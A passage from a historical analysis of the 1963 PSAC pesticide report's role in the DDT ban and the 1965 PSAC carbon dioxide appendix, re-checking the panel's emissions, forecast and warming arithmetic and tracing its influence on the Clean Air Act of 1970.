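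The panel had also wanted outside scrutiny of federal spraying, but the early response was modest. The Department of Agriculture set up a group to review its own programmes continuously, and in May 1964 the old interdepartmental review board was still approving projects.

Primack and von Hippel's claim that the report helped turn policy away from mass eradication is hard to test. EPA reports that the Department of Agriculture's DDT spraying fell from 4.9 million acres in 1957 to just over 100,000 in 1967, but it gives no figures for the years in between, and it dates the start of the reduction to 1958, five years before the report. The department also hadn't abandoned eradication in 1964. A new fire ant bait needed only a seventh of an ounce of insecticide per acre, and the department praised it in its budget request as a better means of eradication.

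Ending these campaigns helped birds in the treated areas a great deal but barely reduced national DDT use. The Department of Agriculture had applied about 9.5 million pounds of DDT in its joint programmes with the states from 1945 to 1958, which is as much as the whole country used in about six weeks of 1959. To reduce DDT use substantially, the government had to cut private use, above all by cotton growers.

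### How DDT lost its registrations

The Department of Agriculture cancelled its first DDT registrations in November 1967, four and a half years after the report. By April 1969 it had ended DDT's use against house flies and roaches, in milk rooms, and on the leaves of more than 17 crops. In August 1970 it extended the cancellations to 50 food crops, farm animals, flowers and ornamental lawns. These limits were binding but left out cotton, which received more than 80 percent of the DDT that Americans used from 1970 to 1972. In December 1970 the department was still telling EPA that DDT was essential against ten kinds of cotton pest.

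The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a group of scientists and lawyers that had been litigating since 1967, obtained a court order that made EPA begin proceedings against every DDT product still on the market. EPA issued the notices in January 1971.

The notices did not stop sales, because EPA chose cancellation, which let companies keep selling until the process ended. Suspension could have taken a product off the market while the case went on, but unlike cancellation, it required evidence of an imminent hazard to the public. This difference accounts for much of the delay that followed. EPA confirmed its decision not to suspend after hearing from a scientific advisory committee that Montrose Chemical, the last American manufacturer of DDT, had requested.

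Thirty-one companies that mixed DDT into finished products then demanded a hearing. It ran from August 1971 to March 1972, with 125 expert witnesses and a transcript of 9,312 pages. On 14 June 1972 EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, cancelled the remaining uses on crops, effective at the end of the year. He found that DDT persisted, travelled, built up in food chains and had toxic effects, and that farmers had effective substitutes that did less harm to the environment. He weighed these findings together, so his conclusion that cotton growers could do without DDT was as important as any finding about birds.

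The order exempted exports, public health uses and a few minor crop uses. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973), EPA cancelled the last agricultural registrations in April 1973. Ruckelshaus had delayed the main ban by six months so that farmers could learn to handle the substitutes, including the highly toxic organic phosphates.

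The industry appealed to overturn the order, while EDF appealed to extend it to the exempt uses. In December 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the ban because the record contained "substantial evidence" for it. Under that test, judges ask whether the evidence could reasonably support the agency's decision, and they need not agree with it.

Ruckelshaus made his decision four months before Nixon signed the 1972 pesticide act, so he acted under the older law as Congress had amended it in 1964. That amendment is probably the closest connection between the PSAC report and the ban. In 1963 a company could have responded to a refusal by demanding registration under protest, then kept selling until the government won in court. By 1971 companies could no longer do this and had to argue their case before scientists and at a hearing. The panel had suggested public hearings for companies that objected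 to a refusal.

The 1972 act applied to far more than one chemical, and it required companies to submit extensive data on the hazards of old products as well as new ones. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) put the number of products at 40,000, with some 1,400 active ingredients. EPA could not keep up, and in August 1976 it suspended the review of old registrations. The panel had complained in 1963 that tolerances for common pesticides rested on poor evidence, and thirteen years later the government still had not finished checking the evidence for products already on sale.

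The panel had been more worried about dieldrin's effects on people than about DDT's, yet the government acted against DDT first. The Environment & Society Portal reports that EPA eventually banned or severely restricted all six chemicals Carson had attacked, including dieldrin and aldrin, and credits the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Crediting the Act can't be right for DDT, which had already lost its crop registrations by then.

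### How much of the fall came before the ban

EPA's review gives American use of DDT for each year, from Agriculture Department statistics. The figures below are in millions of pounds.

| Year | DDT used | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 79 | Peak year |
| 1960 | 70 | |
| 1961 | 64 | |
| 1962 | 67 | *Silent Spring* |
| 1963 | 61 | PSAC pesticide report |
| 1964 | 51 | End of protest registration |
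| 1965 | 53 | |
| 1966 | 47 | |
| 1967 | 40 | First cancellations, in November |
| 1968 | 33 | |
| 1969 | 30 | |
| 1970 | 25 | EPA takes over, in December |
| 1971 | 18 | Notices against all remaining uses |
| 1972 | 22 | Ban takes effect on 31 December |

All of this decline came before the ban took effect. Use fell by 57 million pounds between 1959 and 1972, and about two-thirds of that fall had happened by the end of 1967, when Agriculture had only just begun to cancel registrations. (EPA's shorter history puts use in the early 1970s at just under 12 million pounds, which would make the fall before the ban larger still.)

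Whether the PSAC report appears to have contributed to the decline depends partly on the starting year. Measured from the 1959 peak, the decline was well under way by 1963, and its pace hardly changed afterwards. Use fell by an average of 4.4 million pounds a year in the four years up to 1963 and 5.2 million a year in the next four. But 1959 was an unusually high year. From 1956 to 1962, use fluctuated between 64 and 79 million pounds, and the largest single drop after the peak came between 1963 and 1964. This pattern is more consistent with the report having had an effect, but it is still weak evidence, because use had fallen even further in 1954, to 45 million pounds, and was back at 75 million two years later.

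EPA gives four reasons for the long decline: insects' growing resistance to DDT, better alternatives, public concern, and government restrictions. Resistance was severe on cotton. Growers first sprayed more often or more heavily, then turned to other chemicals or to mixtures. DDT also killed the insects that preyed on bollworms, so spraying against boll weevils could cause a bollworm problem. By January 1972 a conference of cotton specialists listed eight pests as resistant to DDT in at least one state, with resistant bollworms in twelve states. The specialists recommended DDT against only three of 21 cotton pests, and had alternatives for all three.

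Manufacturers had also been leaving the business. Thirteen companies made DDT in the early 1950s, and by 1971 only Montrose was left. American farmers would probably have used much less DDT by 1972 even if PSAC had never studied it. The report may have added to public concern and encouraged officials to recommend other methods, but the annual totals don't separate that effect from the effect of resistance.

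The domestic figures also leave out most of the DDT that American factories produced. Production peaked at about 188 million pounds in 1963, the year of the report. Companies exported 114 million pounds that year and still exported 82 million in 1969, much of it for malaria control. The panel had warned of DDT in fish far out at sea, so reducing its use on American farms alone could only partly address the panel's concern.

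### Nine years and a lawsuit

The objection to calling this a success is that the government readily restricted its own spraying and paid for studies, but took nine years to stop the main commercial use, and then acted under a court order. Primack and von Hippel concede much of this, and credit groups such as EDF with the later work against commercial misuse. EDF had to sue because the PSAC report had not persuaded the Agriculture Department.

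One reply is that the evidence improved in the meantime. Ruckelshaus relied partly on findings that DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, thins the shells of birds' eggs so that fewer chicks hatch. The 1963 panel had not described this harm. Researchers had compared museum eggshells with newer ones and found that shells became markedly thinner after DDT came into use. This was the sort of wildlife research the panel had asked for, and it gave the government a much stronger case in a long hearing against determined opponents.

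That reply explains the delay but only weakly justifies it, because the panel had proposed restricting pesticides on reasonable doubt so that the government would not have to wait for proof of this quality. By the time the proof was ready, DDT was also losing its value to farmers, so the ban cost much less than it would have in 1963. Cotton growers in the Southeast had used DDT on about half their acreage, and their average yield rose from 427 pounds an acre in 1972 to 459 the year after the ban. In the Mississippi Delta, yields rose slightly in 1973 and fell sharply in 1974, a drop the Agriculture Department attributed mainly to floods and bad weather.

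The ban still made a difference, since users could not return to DDT at will when pests flared up. EPA allowed the Forest Service to spray it against a moth epidemic in 1974, but refused Louisiana's 1975 request to put 2.25 million pounds on cotton. Off Long Island, the number of young ospreys leaving the nest each year rose from 4 to 26 as DDE residues fell.

### Carson without the committee

Another objection is that *Silent Spring* would have produced the same results without PSAC. Carson's book prompted both the panel's inquiry and Ribicoff's hearings. The Environment & Society Portal calls Stewart Udall, the Secretary of the Interior, "an immediate convert" to her view. He invited her to speak to an influential group at Robert Kennedy's house and became the government's main advocate of pesticide regulation. So he may well have been acting on Carson's argument and not the panel's when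 he told his bureaus in 1964 to avoid DDT and related compounds.

The objection is weaker for Agriculture, whose leaders had no such sympathy for Carson. The 1964 agreement and the $29 million request both cite the PSAC report as their basis. The department clearly wanted research money, so it may have cited the report to justify a request it already wanted to make. The agreement is better evidence of the report's influence, because it gave two other departments a right to question Agriculture's decisions. Agriculture seems unlikely to have volunteered that in response to a book it had spent two years disputing.

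The report also led to at least one discovery. Primack and von Hippel say that laboratory tests following its recommendations showed that the weedkiller 2,4,5-T could cause birth defects. Carson had called for such tests too, but PSAC was better placed to get the government to pay for them.

Primack and von Hippel put the most emphasis on the report's effect on scientific opinion. They admit it "may be grandiloquent" to call PSAC a high court of science on pesticides, but they credit it with moving the dispute from personal abuse to reasoned argument. Comparing two committees gives them some support. Baldwin's committee at the National Academy, which reported before the panel did, had largely avoided the question of persistence. In 1969 another committee, working for the Agriculture Department under the National Academies, concluded that long-lived pesticides "should not be needlessly released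 into the biosphere" while so little was known about their behaviour. This was close to the panel's reasoning, which the Academy had shown little interest in before.

The 1969 committee had six more years of research than the 1963 panel, so the panel was only one of several influences. Scientists also did not fully agree, and the committee still called persistent pesticides "essential in certain situations" and expected no decrease in overall pesticide use. EPA later wrote that the committee's report, the two PSAC reports and the report of the Mrak Commission, a federal inquiry of December 1969, had all recommended phasing out DDT over a limited period, but the 1963 panel had set no period.

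## The 1965 report on atmospheric carbon dioxide

The carbon dioxide panel built its case from fuel statistics, five years of air measurements and some early computer models, and much of its report is arithmetic that a reader can still check. Nobody had yet traced any damage to the carbon dioxide that people had added to the air, so the panel could not point to observed harm, as the pesticide panel could with dead robins and missing salmon.

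### From a New York meeting to a White House panel

On 12 March 1963 the Conservation Foundation, a charity that funded research on natural resources, held a one-day meeting in New York on rising carbon dioxide. Six people took part, according to *1963 Conference Put Carbon Dioxide and Climate Change in the Spotlight* (2024), published by DeSmog, a news site that investigates fossil fuel companies. They included Keeling, who was measuring the gas in Hawaii; Gilbert Plass, a Ford Motor Company physicist who had published several papers on carbon dioxide and climate; and Lionel Walford, a federal fisheries scientist. Keeling and Walford later served on subpanels for the 1965 report. Marc Hudson's *60 years ago today* (2025), on the website All Our Yesterdays, says Revelle attended too. This is probably a mistake, because Revelle is missing from DeSmog's list and from the one in *Climate Change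 and the Clean Air Act of 1970 Part I* (Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues, 2023).

The participants thought it "quite certain" that a continuing rise in carbon dioxide was likely to warm the earth's surface significantly, melt polar ice and raise the sea level. They estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the air by 3.8°F (2.1°C). They wrote that burning all known fuel reserves over 500 years would quadruple the carbon dioxide and cause 7°C of warming. These estimates are inconsistent, because each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so two doublings at 2.1°C each would cause about 4°C.

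DeSmog gives weak evidence for describing the meeting as funded by "Big Oil". Three oil companies gave the foundation a total of $4,500 in 1962, while two Rockefeller charities gave it $35,000. DeSmog does not show that any company paid for the meeting itself.

The foundation mailed 700 copies of its summary. By May 1964 one had reached the air pollution division of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose staff copied passages almost word for word into a draft on research priorities. An interdepartmental committee on atmospheric science had asked for the draft, and that committee reported to a council led by Hornig, the science adviser. DeSmog suggests in a later article in the same series that this is how climate change got onto the White House's agenda. That is plausible, but there were other routes. Revelle had warned senators about carbon dioxide in 1956. According to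 the historian Audrey Loetscher, whom Hudson quotes, a PSAC panel on international science cited the continuous release of the gas in September 1962 as an example of a large-scale experiment on the environment.

In November 1964 a White House task force on pollution reported that people had changed the composition of the atmosphere with radioactive material and carbon dioxide, but it did not discuss how the carbon dioxide might affect the climate. On 13 January 1965 Hornig sent Johnson a memo explaining that the task force would continue as a panel, and listed "the effects of carbon-dioxide on climate" among its topics. DeSmog calls this the earliest known time anyone raised the subject with a president. Johnson sent the members letters of thanks the next day, so he had probably read the memo, though it mentioned climate only in that one item.

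On 8 February Johnson sent Congress a special message on conservation. Physics Today's *Climate Science, 50 Years Later* (2015) quotes his statement that this generation had altered the atmosphere "on a global scale" through radioactive materials and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Hudson thinks that Revelle must have written these words. The more direct source is the task force's report, which has almost the same sentence, though Revelle may have contributed to that too. Both passages describe a change in the air without mentioning a change in climate.

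On 30 July Hornig told Joseph Califano, Johnson's chief domestic adviser, that the pollution panel had set up subpanels, including one on the "greenhouse" effect. The main panel would meet at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in August, and Hornig expected a draft in the autumn. The carbon dioxide panel therefore seems to have had only months for its work.

The political scientists David Hart and David Victor argue that no new evidence prompted the appendix, and that Revelle took an "otherwise unrelated opportunity" to bring climate science to policymakers. Their account is fair to Revelle's motives but understates how new the science was. The panel's central calculation relied on two sets of measurements so recent that the papers describing them were still manuscripts.

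### A few pages in a report on everything

The White House released the report on 6 November 1965. The report was 317 pages long, had taken 15 months and contained more than 100 recommendations, according to the notes to Johnson (1965), *Statement by the President in Response to Science Advisory Committee Report*. The carbon dioxide appendix fills pages 111 to 133.

The main text has a four-sentence paragraph on climate and mentions carbon dioxide briefly in the introduction, in a list of pollution sources, and in a recommendation on measurement. In the climate paragraph, the Environmental Pollution Panel wrote that the air would contain about 25 percent more carbon dioxide by 2000 and warned of "marked changes in climate, not controllable through local or even national efforts". This warning is stronger than most of the appendix, where the carbon dioxide panel carefully separated its measurements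 from its estimates.

The same paragraph puts emissions at 6 billion tons a year, but the table in the appendix gives 11.5 billion tonnes for 1962. Since 6 billion is close to half the appendix's figure, the main text may have mistakenly given the amount that stayed in the air instead of the amount that people produced.

The White House's summary for the press repeated the figures of 6 billion tons and 25 percent but left out the effect on climate. Anyone who read only the summary would have learned that carbon dioxide was increasing but not why it mattered. Johnson's statement did not mention carbon dioxide.

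### How much of the gas stayed in the air

The panel started with United Nations figures for world fuel production. It assumed a carbon content for each fuel and multiplied the mass of carbon by 3.67, because each tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned. The table shows the calculation for 1962.

| Fuel | Production (million tonnes) | Assumed carbon content | Carbon dioxide (billion tonnes) |
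|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1,805 | 75% | 5.0 |
| Lignite | 905 | 45% | 1.5 |
| Oil and other liquids | 1,235 | 86% | 3.9 |
| Natural gas | 440 | 70% | 1.1 |
| Total | 4,385 | | 11.5 |

Burning fossil fuels released 53 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 1958 to 1962. The panel put the amount in the air in 1950 at 2,350 billion tonnes, so the five-year release equaled 2.25 percent of that amount, or 0.45 percent a year.

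Keeling and his colleagues had meanwhile been measuring the air near the top of Mauna Loa, a mountain in Hawaii, and at the South Pole, both far from factories and forests that could distort the readings. In about 15,000 measurements, each accurate to about 0.1 parts per million, they found that carbon dioxide had risen steadily by about 0.23 percent a year, for a total of 1.36 percent from 1958 through 1963.

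Dividing 0.23 by 0.45 gives an airborne fraction of about one half. This is the share of emitted carbon dioxide that stays in the air instead of being taken up by oceans, plants and soils. (Dividing the totals, 1.36 by 2.25, would give 60 percent, but the measurements cover six calendar years and the fuel figures only five.) Until then, most scientists had believed that the ocean would absorb the large majority of any added carbon dioxide. The President's Science Advisory Committee could now tell the president that the gas was accumulating at a known rate that matched the burning of fuel. The climate estimates in the appendix all have weaker support than this finding.

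The panel could not show that the fraction of fossil fuel carbon dioxide staying in the atmosphere had always been one half. Measurements from before 1958 were too rough, so it had to assume that the five years of measurements since then were typical of a century.

### Where the other half went

To find out where the rest of the gas had gone, the panel used carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that cosmic rays produce in the air. Fossil fuels contain none, because they have been underground for millions of years and half of any carbon-14 decays in about six thousand years. Burning them therefore dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. The chemist Hans Suess had found this dilution in tree rings, and the panel took it to be between 1 and 2 percent over the century to 1950.

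By 1950 fossil fuels had produced carbon dioxide equal to about 10 percent of the atmosphere's total. If this had mixed only with the air, it would have diluted the carbon-14 by roughly 10 percent. A dilution of 2 percent means that it had mixed with about five times as much carbon as the air contains. The air accounts for one of those five parts, and plants and soils that exchange carbon with it account for another half to one, which leaves 3 to 3.5 for the ocean. The whole ocean holds nearly 60 times as much carbon dioxide as the air, so only a surface layer about 200 to 240 metres deep had taken part in the mixing.

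Seawater also resists taking up more carbon dioxide. When the amount in the air rises by 12.5 percent, the carbon in the water rises by only 1 percent. If half the emissions stay in the air, an ocean layer holding 3.5 times as much carbon as the air takes up 14 percent of emissions (0.5 × 3.5 ÷ 12.5). The remaining 36 percent must have gone into plants and soils.

Later estimates of the ocean's uptake are much higher. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), a year-by-year table of emissions and uptake compiled by an international group of scientists, puts the ocean's uptake from 1958 to 1962 at about 19 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The panel's rounded estimate of 15 percent of emissions comes to about 8 billion. The panel also calculated that if the carbon-14 had fallen by only 1 percent, the ocean would have taken up about a third of emissions, or 17 to 18 billion tonnes,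 which is close to the modern figure. But it thought 1 percent was probably too low and preferred the 15 percent estimate.

This mistake had little effect on the accuracy of the forecast, which depended on how much carbon dioxide stayed in the air and not on where the rest went.

### The forecast for the year 2000

The panel added up the carbon dioxide that fossil fuels would have produced between 1860 and 2000, and assumed that half of it would still be in the air. By the end of 1959 the total was 13.8 percent of the carbon dioxide in the 1950 atmosphere. The panel calculated that the total would reach about 28 percent by 2000 if fuel use stopped growing. If use grew by 3.2 percent a year, the average for the past century, the total would reach 42 percent. At 5 percent a year, the rate since 1954, it would be close to 60 percent. Half of these totals gives a rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide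 of 14 to 30 percent. For its later calculations the panel used 25 percent, which it derived from a United Nations projection of energy use.

These percentages cover the rise since the 19th century, including the part that had already happened. In the appendix, the panel compared the 25 percent with "the amount present during the 19th Century". But the main text gives the figure as 25 percent more "than at present", and the White House repeated those words.

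Converting the forecasts to concentrations shows that the difference is large. The panel put the 1950 level at 300 parts per million. Half of the 10.3 percent that fossil fuels had produced by then is about 15.5 parts per million, so the 19th-century level would have been about 284.5. Adding the forecast rises of about 42 to 88 parts per million gives the figures below. The last forecast in the table starts from the 320 parts per million actually in the air in 1965.

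| Forecast | Carbon dioxide in 2000 (parts per million) |
|---|---|
| Fuel use stays constant | 326 |
| Fuel use grows 3.2% a year | 347 |
| 25% above the 19th century | 356 |
| Fuel use grows 5% a year | 373 |
| 25% above "present" (main text) | 400 |
| Observed | 369 |

The observed carbon dioxide level is near the top of the appendix's range but well below the figure in the main text, which atmospheric carbon dioxide did not reach until about 2015.

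Some later accounts praise the forecast for the wrong reason. Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015) calls the panel's range of 14 to 30 percent an "on-target estimate" and compares it with a rise of 15.5 percent between 1965 and 2000. But about 7 points of the forecast rise had already occurred by 1960, so the panel was forecasting a further rise of only about 7 to 23 percent. The error is easy to miss because the actual rise falls within both ranges. Since 15.5 percent is near the bottom of the 14 to 30 percent range, the comparison makes the panel seem to have leaned towards alarm, when its middle estimate, measured from the correct base, was too low.

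Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against climate science, correctly measures the predicted 25 percent rise from the pre-industrial level. DeSmog does too, but it overstates the prediction's success by crediting it with "remarkable accuracy". *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, puts this year's level at 427.7 parts per million, 54 percent above pre-industrial. That implies a pre-industrial level of about 278 parts per million, so the rise by 2000 was about 33 percent.

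The panel also estimated that burning all recoverable fossil fuel, three-quarters of it coal and lignite, would produce over three times as much carbon dioxide as the air contained. If half of that stayed in the air, the concentration would rise by nearly 170 percent, which the panel rounded up to nearly 200 percent in its conclusions. If fuel use kept growing at the existing rate, people could come close to using up the reserves within 150 years.

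### Fuel, forests and some luck

The panel's forecast was right partly because its errors cancelled. The modern carbon budget allows separate checks of the emissions and the airborne fraction. The table sums the annual figures from 1860 to 1999 and uses the panel's unit, the percentage of the carbon dioxide in the air in 1950.

| | Panel's middle forecast | Modern estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by fossil fuels (and, in the modern estimate, cement) | 42% | 43% |
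| Produced by clearing land | None | 31% |
| Rise in the air | 21% | 27% |

The projection for fossil fuels matches actual emissions almost exactly, partly because of an arithmetical slip. The panel described its lowest path as fuel use "constant at the 1959 level", but that path added 3.5 percent of the carbon dioxide in the 1950 atmosphere per decade, which was the average rate for the 1950s. By 1959 the rate was 4.4 percent a decade. The other two paths also began too low. Growth of 3.2 percent a year from the actual 1959 rate would have brought the total to about 50 percent by 2000. Actual emissions grew by only about 2.6 percent a year, so the projection's low start and high growth rate nearly cancelled out.

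The panel underestimated one large source of carbon dioxide, the clearing of land. When people cut down forests and plough grassland, the carbon in the trees and soil returns to the air. The panel estimated that ploughing new farmland since the mid-19th century had released carbon dioxide equal to less than 5 percent of the amount in the atmosphere. The modern estimate for all land clearing from 1860 to 1959 is about 20 percent, more than fossil fuels produced in the same period. Clearing may have released 39 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 1958 to 1962, compared with 46 billion from fossil fuels and cement, although the panel believed that fossil fuels were the only significant source for that period.

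The panel had tried to rule out other sources of carbon dioxide with its carbon-14 calculation. It reasoned that if there had been another source, plants and soils would have had to absorb so much extra carbon that somebody would have noticed the increase. This test could not detect land clearing, because carbon gained by some land would have replaced carbon lost from other land, leaving the total much the same.

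The missing source helps explain why carbon dioxide rose more than the panel's method predicted. The rise to 2000 equaled 62 percent of fossil emissions, and nearly half of the panel's shortfall had already arisen by 1959. However, the modern budget for 1958 to 1962 leaves about 25 billion tonnes of emissions unaccounted for, more than a quarter of the total, so its estimate for clearing in those years may be too high.

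These corrections would not have changed the warning much. A government that relied on the appendix would have slightly underestimated the amount of carbon dioxide in the air in 2000 and attributed all of the increase to burning fuel.

### How much warming

To estimate the effect on temperature, the panel used data from a 1963 paper by the meteorologist Fritz Möller. The panel calculated that 25 percent more carbon dioxide could warm the air near the ground by 0.6°C to 4°C.

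That range is wide because it covers two assumptions about water vapour, which also traps heat. The low end is the warming expected if the amount of water in the air stays the same as the air warms, and the high end is the warming expected if the relative humidity stays the same. Warm air can hold more water than cold air, so constant relative humidity means more vapour, which warms the air further. The panel did not say which assumption was closer to the truth.

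The report said that Möller's figures were probably too high. He had calculated the balance of radiation at the ground but left out two other ways the ground loses heat. Evaporating water absorbs heat and releases it higher up when it condenses, and rising air carries heat away directly. Without these processes, too much of the extra heat stayed at the surface in his calculation.

The upper end of the range looks very high when applied to a doubling of carbon dioxide. The panel reckoned that a doubling would have about three times the effect of a 25 percent rise, which gives a range of 1.8°C to 12°C. By 1979, a National Academy of Sciences report had put the eventual warming from a doubling, usually called climate sensitivity, at about 3°C (Rahmstorf, 2015). By the panel's ratio, a 25 percent rise would then cause about 1°C of warming.

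Syukuro Manabe of the Weather Bureau was already building models that dealt with part of Möller's problem. In his models, rising air kept the change of temperature with height close to observed values. He found that the carbon dioxide already in the air kept the ground at middle latitudes about 10°C warmer than it would be with none. With the amount of water vapour held constant, adding more carbon dioxide warmed the surface somewhat less than Möller had estimated. The panel reported no result from Manabe for constant relative humidity, the case for which Möller had obtained his figure of 4°C.

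Manabe's clearest result was for the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. There, 25 percent more carbon dioxide would cool the air by perhaps 2°C at a height of 30 kilometres and 4°C at 40. The panel therefore called significant changes in the stratosphere almost certain, but wrote only that the increase "may be sufficient" to change the climate measurably. Later quotations sometimes omit this distinction. A 2015 editorial from *Science*, reprinted in *Physics Today*, uses the phrase "almost certainly cause significant changes" but leaves out the stratosphere, which makes the panel seem nearly certain about the climate as a whole.

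Past temperatures did not show clearly whether carbon dioxide was warming the climate. The world had warmed by about 0.5°C between 1885 and 1940, and the English engineer G. S. Callendar had attributed the warming to carbon dioxide, which he thought had risen by at least 10 percent. The panel calculated that fossil fuels had raised it by only 4 percent before 1940, probably too little to explain the warming. The modern carbon budget puts the rise at about 8 percent, because land clearing also added carbon dioxide, so Callendar's figure was closer than the panel's. After 1940 the world cooled by about 0.1°C over two decades, even though more than 40 percent of all fossil carbon dioxide to that point was emitted in those years. The panel concluded that "climatic 'noise'" from other causes had hidden at least part of any effect.

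Carbon dioxide, the best-measured possible cause of warming, was increasing faster, but warming had given way to cooling. The panel reported the cooling even though it could make its warning less persuasive to the president. It also said that better models might allow useful predictions within two or three years.

### Melting Antarctica

The panel discussed the melting of Antarctica to show how long it would take, because other people had suggested that the ice might melt catastrophically fast. As Physics Today points out, the panel did not present melting as likely, though popular accounts often include it among the report's predictions.

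The panel estimated that Antarctica had 14 million square kilometres of ice about 3 kilometres thick, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ tonnes. Melting that much ice takes about 4 × 10²⁴ calories. Winds and currents were carrying about 10²² calories a year towards the pole. If this flow grew by 10 percent, or 10²¹ calories a year, and all of the increase went into melting ice, the ice would take 4,000 years to melt.

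To estimate faster melting, the panel supposed that more carbon dioxide would change the radiation reaching the earth's surface by 2 percent, which it thought possible by 2000. Over the whole planet, a 2 percent change is about 2 × 10²² calories a year. If half of that energy melted Antarctic ice, the ice would be gone in 400 years. This is an extreme assumption, because Antarctica covers less than 3 percent of the earth's surface.

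The panel estimated that the melting would raise sea level by 400 feet. If the melting took 1,000 years, it noted, the sea would rise 40 feet a century, about a hundred times the rate at the time. The panel's own figure of 4 × 10¹⁶ tonnes implies a somewhat smaller rise, because that much water spread over about 360 million square kilometres of ocean would be 111 metres deep, or about 365 feet.

According to modern surveys, the Antarctic ice averages closer to 2 kilometres thick and has a volume of about 27 million cubic kilometres, compared with the panel's 42 million. Melting it all would raise the sea by about 58 metres (190 feet). This is less than the panel's estimate, partly because some of the ice already lies below sea level. If the ice took 1,000 years to melt, the sea would rise 19 feet a century, rather than the panel's 40.

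In another respect the estimate was too reassuring. The panel considered only how fast heat could melt the ice where it lay. Ice can also slide into the sea, and it raises the sea level as soon as it floats, before it melts, so the heat calculation does not set an upper limit on how fast the sea could rise.

The panel discussed other effects more briefly. It expected surface water in warm and temperate seas to warm as much as the air, and noted that warming in the North Atlantic had already moved cod north to Greenland. Rivers and lakes would become slightly more acidic, with no significant effect on most plants. Plants might grow faster where water and nutrients were plentiful. Some of these changes would be welcome, and the panel wrote only that the change in climate "could be deleterious" to people.

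### What the panel proposed

Most of the panel's requests were for measurement. It wanted the Weather Bureau and its partners to keep measuring carbon dioxide precisely "for the next several decades". It also asked for broader studies of how the ocean and living things absorb and release the gas, and for worldwide monitoring of temperatures in the stratosphere, where it expected the clearest signal. These measurements would test the predictions of the new computer models. In the main report, the Environmental Pollution Panel included the carbon dioxide measurements in a list of baseline programmes and assigned them to the agency that had just absorbed the Weather Bureau. All of these requests count as research and monitoring on the scale of responses set out earlier.

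The panel's most ambitious idea was to cool the earth deliberately, which scientists now call geoengineering. Making the earth's surface reflect more sunlight could offset any warming from carbon dioxide. The panel suggested scattering small, bright, floating particles over large areas of ocean, preferably in the tropics, where sunlight is strongest. Partially covering a square mile might cost $100. At that rate, a 1 percent change in reflectivity would cost about $500 million a year, which the panel did not consider excessive given the importance of climate. The particles might also help prevent hurricanes.

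At $100 a square mile, $500 million pays for 5 million square miles, an area larger than the United States. The panel did not say how long the particles would stay afloat and bright, and its annual cost estimate is correct only if one treatment lasts a year. If the particles sank or washed ashore within a month, the cost would be twelve times as high. The panel also did not discuss what they might do to fish, plankton or beaches. Other subpanels in the same volume described at length the harm done by other substances spread over land and water.

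The panel also proposed research on seeding high, thin clouds. Its reasoning here is harder to follow, because it had just cited Manabe's finding that such clouds tend to warm the air near the ground. The panel seems to have hoped that clouds in the right places would change the circulation of the atmosphere helpfully, but it did not explain how.

The panel wanted scientists to explore these methods "thoroughly", but did not yet ask the government to use them. It had attributed the rise to burning coal, oil and gas, and the lowest of its three forecasts assumed that fuel use would stop growing. Two years earlier, the Conservation Foundation's group had written that relief was likely only through "some new source of power". The carbon dioxide panel did not mention other sources of energy, and its appendix did not propose that anyone burn less fuel.

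## The case that the carbon dioxide warning shaped the law: the Clean Air Act of 1970

Five years after the carbon dioxide report, Congress passed the law that EPA eventually used to limit carbon dioxide. The Clean Air Act of 1970 instructed EPA to control air pollutants that endanger public health or welfare, and defined welfare to include effects on "weather" and "climate". Oreskes and colleagues, a group of historians, argue that the legislators who wrote the Act chose those words knowing about the carbon dioxide problem, in part because of the PSAC report. If they are right, the government did more in response to the warning than the panel had requested, since the panel had not asked for any limits.

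The carbon dioxide warning shaped the Clean Air Act of 1970 only if officials and legislators knew of it, their knowledge influenced the people who drafted the Act, and Congress meant to let the EPA limit carbon dioxide. The evidence that officials and legislators knew of the warning is very strong, but the evidence about what Congress intended is much weaker.

### How the warning spread

The White House did little to spread the carbon dioxide warning and left climate out of its public statements. Early magazine articles drew on other sources. *The Rotarian* explained the greenhouse effect in July 1965, four months before the report came out. In December, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's business review discussed carbon dioxide in connection with the Conservation Foundation's work.

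The report's own influence is easier to trace through its forecast of a 25 percent rise by 2000. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, cited the report for this figure in a public health journal in 1968. The same year James Russell Wiggins, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that carbon dioxide had already risen by close to 10 percent and that the increase would "probably total about 25 per cent" by 2000. His figures match the report's appendix, which counts the rise from the 19th century, and suggest that somebody in the government had read the appendix itself. In 1970 *Fortune* predicted "another 25 percent", repeating the mistake in the report's main text.

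Some agencies took up carbon dioxide as a research subject. In 1966 the interdepartmental committee on atmospheric science sent Hornig a report that made the effects of carbon dioxide on the weather a priority for study. By 1969 the agency that was supposed to carry out the panel's measurements was telling a House committee about its monitoring on Mauna Loa, which had begun before the panel existed.

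In the House, a science subcommittee under Emilio Daddario of Connecticut summarised the PSAC report in 1966, including the carbon dioxide panel's requests for measurement and research. The subcommittee also proposed an "early warning" system for environmental damage, partly because rising seas could submerge Seattle or San Diego. But the subcommittee did not draft the Clean Air Act.

Some of what reached Congress was alarming and wrong. In February 1970 a House witness and a senator each put an article by the British writer Lord Ritchie-Calder, just printed in *Sports Illustrated*, into the record. He wrote that the world might warm by 3.6°C within 40 to 50 years, and advised readers not to take 99-year leases on property at sea level. Plass, the Ford physicist, had calculated 3.6°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but the panel forecast an increase of only 25 percent by 2000.

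Better-informed officials were more cautious. In 1969 a constituent asked Senator Henry Jackson of Washington to have somebody refute the poet Allen Ginsberg, who had said on television that pollution from cars could melt the polar ice caps. Jackson passed the letter to Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser. DuBridge replied that carbon dioxide was increasing and that the greenhouse effect was real, but that the effect on the climate was "by no means clear". He thought it was important to find out what the effect would be before it was too late.

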